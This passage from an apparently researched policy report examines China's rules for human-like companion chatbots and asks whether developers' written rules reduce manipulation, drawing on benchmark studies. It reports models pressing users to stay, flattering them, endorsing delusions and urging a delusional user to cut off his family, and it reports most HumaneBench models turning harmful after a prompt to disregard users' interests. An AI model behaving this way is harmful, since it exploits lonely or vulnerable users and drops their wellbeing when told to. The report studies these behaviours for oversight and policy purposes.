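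The draft would have required companies to get separate consent before training on any of their users' conversations. This would have made it harder to train on users' reactions, the method that produced manipulative models in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' simulations. The final text lets companies train on many ordinary conversations without asking, and these might include some in which the chatbot successfully pressured a user to stay longer.

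### Assessments and penalties

A provider must assess the safety of its service before launching it, when it adds related features, and when new technology changes the service substantially. It must also do this when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when there are risks to national security or the public interest. It sends its assessment to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews these reports every year. App stores must check that apps have met these requirements, and may reject or remove an app that hasn't.

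A regulator can ask about a product before anyone has become attached to it, which is an advantage over laws that depend on someone suing after an injury. However, Just Security points out that emotional dependence isn't one of the eight areas the assessment covers. Dependence would appear only indirectly, for example in figures on how long people use the service.

How a service treats users who leave isn't one of the areas either. The draft would have required providers to report on how they carried out a long list of duties, including the one on leaving. The final list covers safeguards, training data, emergencies, numbers and ages of users, minors and older people, complaints and known problems, plus a catch-all. A company could address every item without testing what its characters say when someone tries to log off. If provincial regulators asked for a few hundred simulated conversations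 in which users try to leave, they would learn more about compliance with Article 19 than from the company's description of its safeguards.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators first warn the company and order it to fix the problem, and they may also suspend new registrations. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger someone's life or health and cause actual harm. New York's new law allows a fine almost as large for every violation. Losing the service or its place in the app stores would matter much more to a large company than the Chinese fine.

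### Political limits in the same rules

The Measures also control political speech. The first item in Article 8 forbids content that incites subversion of state power, promotes separatism, goes against socialist core values or spreads "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Article 11 requires training data to conform to socialist core values. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the aims of the Measures include safeguarding national security and protecting people's rights.

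General assistants that fall outside the Measures still face these limits. 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the earlier set of rules on generative AI, applies to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 likewise requires providers to uphold socialist core values and forbids content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. Doubao's general assistant must therefore follow the rules about politics, even though it may be exempt from the rule about letting people leave.

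The Measures protect users from a company that exploits their loneliness but offer no similar protection from the state, which makes them an uncomfortable model for protecting people's reasoning. Suppose an old man tells his companion chatbot what happened to his brother in the Cultural Revolution. A company worried about historical nihilism might train the chatbot to change the subject or give him an official account that leaves out what he saw. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, that account could well be manipulation, regardless of who ordered it.

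Article 19's duty to let people leave and the political limits don't depend on each other, so another country could adopt the duty without the limits.

### The characters that disappeared in July

Companies reacted before the Measures took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao removed some popular characters in mid-June, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI擬人化互動新規15日上路 豆包、千問AI代理同日下線*. In early July, Doubao and Qwen announced that they would withdraw their custom "agents", mostly characters that users had made. *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (金 and 向, 2026) reports that Qwen would withdraw human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and the rest of its agent service on 15 July. Doubao also chose 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. It gave users until 15 October to save their conversations and suggested they move to Maoxiang.

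Doubao's notice attributed the withdrawal to a "product adjustment" and didn't mention the Measures. *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (吕, 2026) cites industry sources who linked the two. One source called the withdrawal a step to comply with the rules, because a general platform full of user-made characters couldn't meet the review requirements. A content safety worker told the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 that several platforms had withdrawn features before finishing their risk assessments.

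The new rules are probably the main reason Doubao and Qwen withdrew their agent features, though cost may well have made the decision easier. 鲍 (2026), in *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能*, describes chatting with characters as a business that uses a lot of computing power and earns little, and notes that Qwen had opened its agent tools to outside businesses in June. But cost doesn't explain why two rivals stopped at the same time, or why ByteDance sent its users to another of its own apps, where it would still have to pay for the computing.

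The withdrawals were a rather crude response to manipulation. 吕 points out that ByteDance still let people create human-like characters on Maoxiang and on Coze, its tool for building agents. Moving a possessive character to another app doesn't change how it behaves, though it might help if that app has better safeguards. Just Security cites Chinese reports that Maoxiang already had a review and anti-addiction system.

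Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July is less reassuring, at least for minors. According to Just Security, the company "may" require age verification, and users or their guardians generally have to turn on the minor mode themselves, although it can also start when a user admits to being underage. In that mode, the app offers only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. None of them seems likely to press a child to stay up late, but a child who doesn't disclose their age may never be switched to minor mode.

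Some users lost companions they had talked to for years, with less than two weeks' notice. A few asked why the companies couldn't verify people's identities or charge for the feature instead of ending it. The Measures require companies to give notice before closing a service but don't specify how much. Longer notice might have been kinder to people who were already dependent.

On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that a campaign against misuse of AI had removed more than 14,000 agents. The examples that 金 and 向 give are gambling agents and agents for "undressing" people in pictures, all on MiniMax's platform, so the total doesn't show how many, if any, had manipulated users. Officials had also briefed nearly a hundred platforms on the Measures and told them to guard against emotional dependence and pressure to spend.

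### When a company leaves the rule to the state

If a Chinese developer's user agreement contained nothing about chatbots manipulating users, readers could interpret the omission in two quite different ways.

Chinese developers may have little to gain from publishing their own rules against emotional manipulation, because the state already forbids it. A company's more detailed rules may be in places the public doesn't see, such as internal reviews and the assessments it sends to regulators. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) contrasts a Chinese approach, in which the state builds values into the technology, with an American one that relies on procedural limits. If the state supplies the values, one wouldn't expect each company to publish its own constitution.

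The other reading is that developers wait for the regulator to tell them what to do. A company that writes a rule early may restrict a popular product more than its rivals do, and may have to rewrite the rule when the regulator chooses different words. The timing in July fits this reading, because the companies had offered custom characters for a long time and withdrew them only as the deadline approached. 吕 reported that the authorities still hadn't published detailed standards by then, so a company that wanted to redesign its characters couldn't be sure what the authorities would accept.

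The withdrawals make the second reading more likely but don't prove it. A company might have had good rules for its own characters but been unable to check the millions its users had made.

Developers may have left manipulation out of their documents because the law already dealt with it, but this explains the omission only where the state's rules apply. Those rules may not cover general assistants, and they probably don't cover people who use Talkie abroad, so developers who relied on the law would still need their own rules for these users. One could look for such rules in the terms and technical reports for DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao, Kimi and Talkie, in both Chinese and English, since a company may promise different things to different users. Finding one would count against the idea that developers only wait for instructions, while finding none would be hard to explain by saying that the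 law already covers manipulation.

Article 19 leaves developers of companion apps in China to decide whether "goodnight" counts as asking to leave, how many replies the character may send afterwards, and whether those replies may express sadness. A company that complies must already have made these decisions, and publishing them would let users check whether its characters follow them.

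## Whether written rules go with less manipulative chatbots

Outsiders can check whether a chatbot follows its developer's published rules, but it is harder to find out whether writing those rules changed the chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules about manipulating or isolating users, and most other developers haven't, so an obvious approach is to compare the two groups' models on independent tests. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually do better, but there are many exceptions, and the rules may not be the reason for the difference.

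### How a rule could change a chatbot

A written rule can affect a chatbot most directly through training. The people or models that grade replies can use it to decide what to mark down, and staff can follow it when they write example conversations. DeepMind's work on Sparrow showed that such training can reduce violations considerably, but a rule would probably have much less effect if the graders never used it.

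A rule can also restrain the teams that build products. If xAI had forbidden its chatbots to make users feel guilty about leaving, whoever instructed Ani to act jealous would at least have had to ask for an exception.

Publishing the rule lets outsiders test the model against it and lets lawyers quote it. Developers already face considerable legal pressure. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking, and a demand by 42 US states that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". A company that manipulates users after promising not to may be easier to sue for misleading them, which gives cautious companies a reason not to make the promise.

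### Friendship and keeping users talking

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, for "dark patterns", a web-design term for features that manipulate users, often for profit. It used 660 prompts meant to provoke six such patterns. One of these, "user retention", means trying to create a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. Each model answered each prompt once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then judged the answers, and human experts reviewed samples of the judgments.

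The table shows the percentage of replies with each pattern, with a range for developers that had several models in the test. The average also includes harmful content, favoring the developer's own brand, and changing a text's meaning when summarizing or rephrasing it.

| Developer | Average of all six patterns | User retention | Seeming human | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (4 models) | 30–36 | 41–84 | 1–16 | 1–4 |
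| Google (3) | 48–56 | 78–91 | 34–64 | 7–16 |
| OpenAI (4) | 48–61 | 65–95 | 13–66 | 9–26 |
| Mistral (2) | 56–59 | 65–93 | 50–76 | 23–32 |
| Meta (1) | 61 | 97 | 60 | 24 |

Kran and colleagues note that models from the same developer tend to have similar rates, and suggest that this may reflect the developer's values, policies and attitude to safety. Anthropic's low average fits this idea, but its results on user retention don't. Its 2023 principles discouraged chatbots from implying that they have feelings and from building a relationship with the user. If Anthropic was still using these principles when it trained the Claude 3 models, the one about feelings may have worked, but the one about relationships evidently didn't work well. Claude 3 Opus tried to create a sense of friendship in 84% of its replies, compared with 65% for Mixtral, a model from Mistral, whose usage policy restricts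 only its customers.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) looked more closely at companionship. They collected Reddit posts in which people described emotional relationships with AI, sorted the users' behavior into types, and had language models write 368 messages showing those types of behavior. In one, a user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, then rated the chatbots' replies for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery or attempts to keep the user talking, and for traits that set limits, such as suggesting a friend or a professional.

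All four models in the test encouraged companionship more than they set limits. Google's Gemma 3 did this the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Microsoft's model did best about a year before the company published its code of conduct for AI. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users wrote about love or friendship, but when users revealed a vulnerability, it set limits as rarely as Gemma did. For example, when a user with anxiety and depression wrote that the conversations had been a lifesaver, Claude replied that these feelings were valid, while Phi-4 suggested also talking to a mental health professional.

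One judge and one reply per message provide weak evidence for a ranking. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the same measures with three judges, and all three ratings differed in only about 1.6% of cases. This is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't show how often two judges outvoted the third.

HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, tests whether a model protects users' wellbeing and whether it still does so when instructed not to. According to Bellan's (2025) TechCrunch article, *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*, the benchmark has 800 scenarios, which three models judged alongside some manual scoring. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that the models behaved acceptably by default, but that 10 of the 15 turned harmful after a simple prompt to disregard people's interests. Bellan counts 14 models rather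 than 15, and reports that Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest score, −0.94.

GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still did well under the harmful prompt. All four come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so this result is the most favorable to written rules. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two months before it added its rule on respecting users' real-world ties, so that rule can't explain why GPT-5 did well.

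### Users with delusions

Tests with delusional users show some of the clearest differences between developers. Encouraging a delusion often, but not always, meets El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation.

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models this way in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026). One of them played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. In September 2025, he had a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant, which ended up calling itself Anima and claiming to be conscious. The researchers then gave each model none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a new message from Lee. In some messages, he wanted to cut off his family, hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist or start a romance with the chatbot.

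Human raters scored 195 replies for risk and safety, each from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written which reply. The risk score covers behavior such as accepting or adding to the delusion. The safety score covers behavior such as challenging it or referring Lee to other people for help.

| Model | Closest written rule | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | No deceiving or deliberately misleading the user (system prompt) | 1.91 | 0.33 |
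| Gemini 3 Pro | None in the public guidelines for adults | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 version | Predates the rule on real-world ties | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Constitution requires it to be non-manipulative | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | "Respect real-world ties", October 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

When Lee proposed cutting off his family, Grok advised him to block their texts, change his phone number and move if necessary. GPT-5.2 refused to write his family a letter presenting the simulation as real, but drafted one asking for their support. Claude told him that it was a language model reflecting his own ideas back to him. The Guardian's *Grok tells researchers pretending to be delusional ‘drive an iron nail through* (2026) reports that the researchers found Claude the safest, but Claude's scores don't differ significantly from GPT-5.2's.

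The longer conversation made GPT-4o and Gemini riskier but Claude and GPT-5.2 safer. With the full history, Gemini tried to talk Lee out of suicide by telling him, "I am your partner. I am your other half," and that it needed him there. This is the same kind of appeal as in the farewell case, though for a much better purpose. Nicholls and colleagues worry that this mix of attachment and authority could make a vulnerable user dependent.

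Claude's high safety score doesn't rule out users becoming dependent on it either. The researchers recorded warmth separately, and Claude's replies to the full conversation were the warmest in the study. Nicholls told The Guardian that warmth might make a user more receptive to redirection, but might also make them want to keep the relationship going.

### Newer models and mixed results

The newest scores that cover many developers come from Moore and colleagues in August 2026. They used real conversations from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They gave each model up to 20 messages from one of these conversations and had GPT-5.1 judge its next reply. The table shows the percentage of some models' replies that had a given feature, within conversations selected for that feature.

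| Model | Endorses delusion | Romantic interest | Friendship or affection | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 10.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 23.8 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 38.8 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 60.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4 | 28.1 | 25.8 | 14.0 |
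| Qwen3.5-9B (low reasoning) | 9.0 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.4 did well and Grok did badly, as one would expect from their developers' rules. But Claude Opus 4.7 expressed friendship slightly more often than Gemini, and romantic interest slightly more often than the larger Qwen model. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, isn't known to have published a rule like Anthropic's. The small Qwen model rarely encouraged delusions or attachment, but that may be because it responded blandly to everything, since it also almost never discouraged self-harm.

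GPT-5.4 also got worse as conversations grew longer. With 350 earlier messages added, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. This seems to contradict the finding that a long history made GPT-5.2 safer. It may be because GPT-5.2 improved most when it went from no history to some, whereas GPT-5.4 already had enough of the conversation to detect that something was wrong.

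*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between Anthropic's models. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one per day, from an imaginary user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated the replies. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models began to treat the situation as a clinical problem within three to six days and advised the user on most days to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4, from earlier in 2025, never recognized the problem, and neither did DeepSeek-V3 or two Gemini 2.5 models.

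Both versions of GPT-5.1 recognized it but never advised the user to step away. They tended to offer reassurance and present themselves as the user's helper. OpenAI had added its rule against encouraging emotional reliance the month before releasing the models.

### Why the ranking proves little

Of the developers in these tests, only OpenAI and Anthropic have detailed public rules about how a model should treat its user, so anything else the two share could explain their scores equally well. For example, they may put more effort into safety in general. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists results from a broad safety test that isn't specifically about manipulation. OpenAI scored 0.93 out of 1 and Anthropic 0.90, followed by Alibaba at 0.79, Google at 0.74, Meta at 0.71, DeepSeek at 0.48 and xAI at 0.40. A company that carefully trains its model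 to refuse many kinds of harmful requests may also carefully train it not to exploit lonely people, with or without a written rule.

The rule and the better behavior may also have a common cause. OpenAI faced lawsuits and heavy criticism over GPT-4o in 2025. It then reported that newer models handled mental health and emotional reliance better, and added the rule on real-world ties in the same period. The rule may therefore just record a decision that would have changed the training even without a written rule.

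Another weakness is possible bias in the AI judges. In DarkBench, all three judges came from companies whose models were in the test, and the Gemini judge was more lenient toward other Gemini models when rating whether they favored their own brand. An OpenAI model judged the August test in which GPT-5.4 did so well. In earlier checks, that judge agreed with the majority of human raters in slightly under 80% of cases, which is decent but leaves room for bias. The two studies with human raters avoid this problem, and one of them still put GPT-5.2 and Claude well ahead of Gemini and Grok, so biased judges seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

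Scores also go out of date quickly. Two people could reach opposite conclusions about Anthropic's rules if one tested Claude Sonnet 4 and the other tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moore and colleagues advise against using their results to compare different developers' models because the release dates differ. xAI has since released Grok 4.5 and 4.6, and Google has announced Gemini 4. Developers' own test scores are often newer, but each company chooses and revises its own tests.

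Most of these tests also query the model directly, without the product's system prompt, memory or persona, so a test of Grok 4.1 provides little evidence about Ani, which is instructed to act jealous. The farewell study tested real companion apps, but it didn't examine whether their makers had written rules.

### Rules that show up in replies

A few replies in the delusion study resemble the developers' documents closely enough to suggest that some of the rules influence the model. When Lee asked GPT-5.2 about its consciousness after the full conversation, it told him, "I should never be the only thing holding you steady," which matches the intent of OpenAI's rule about emotional reliance. GPT-5.2 also used a similar metaphor in three answers about consciousness, which Nicholls and colleagues take as a sign of targeted safety training.

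When Lee declared his love without any earlier conversation, Grok replied that it had to be "maximally truthful" and didn't feel the same way. The researchers used no system prompt of their own, so Grok had probably learned this emphasis on truth in training. But when they changed the message to call the chatbot Anima and mention shared discoveries, Grok answered, "I choose you back." It apparently took the extra details as an invitation to role-play and dropped its commitment to truth.

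Claude responded to the same declaration of love by saying it couldn't give "a confident yes or no". Nicholls and colleagues suggest that this answer may come from Anthropic's constitution, which allows Claude to acknowledge uncertainty about consciousness. If they are right, a rule meant to keep Claude honest made it less helpful to a man who needed a clear answer. Claude was much firmer when it had more of the conversation to go on.

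These are interpretations of a few replies, and a carefully trained model might say something like the first without any such rule. Still, the replies suggest that a rule's effect depends on what else is in the conversation.

### The same model with and without the rule

To find out what a rule does, a developer could train the same model twice:

1. Start with two identical copies and a document that includes a rule against pressing users to stay.
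2. Train one copy with the full document and the other with that rule removed, keeping everything else the same. Repeat this several times, because two training runs can differ by chance.
3. Have both versions talk to simulated users for hundreds of turns. Some should be lonely or confused, and all should eventually say goodnight.
4. Ask human raters who don't know which version they are reading to count attempts to keep the user talking. They should also note coldness and needless refusals, since a rule could reduce manipulation by making the chatbot worse company.

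A third version could keep the rule in the document but hide it from the graders. Comparing it with the other two would show whether the rule's text has any effect apart from the grading.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on a public constitution and another on Anthropic's own list of principles. Only Anthropic's list had a principle against building a relationship with the user, so this was close to the training needed to test whether a written rule reduces manipulation. But the two lists differed in many other ways too, and the researchers didn't test for manipulation.

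More recent studies have changed a model's instructions instead of its training. In HumaneBench, telling models to prioritize wellbeing raised their scores by 16% on average, according to ForkLog. This is decent evidence that a written instruction can help, but most of the models also followed the opposite instruction, and the effects of training might last longer.

In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared three approaches in 12-turn conversations: periodic reminders to keep the model grounded, a single safety instruction at the start, and no intervention. They used nine simulated users and hid the instructions from the models that judged the results. The design is good, but 27 conversations are too few to measure a modest effect reliably. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or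 encourages harm?* describes 48,540 conversations with ten models, so a much larger version of the pilot is feasible.

Some instructions work by making the model pay attention to the user's condition. In the simulations in *AI Psychosis* (2026), users' delusional language escalated much less when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user seemed. But in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), models that had to assess a deluded user's distress before replying rated it as moderate in 88% to 99% of late messages, yet often failed to act on it. A rule requiring a chatbot to recognize vulnerable users might therefore achieve little unless it also specifies what the chatbot should do next, such as accepting a goodbye.

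The experiment would measure only how a rule affects a chatbot through training. It couldn't show whether publishing the rule makes product teams more careful or gives lawyers something to use. To find that out, researchers would have to study companies before and after they adopt a rule. For example, they could study the effect of Microsoft's code of September 2026 by testing Copilot's older and newer models with the same conversations.
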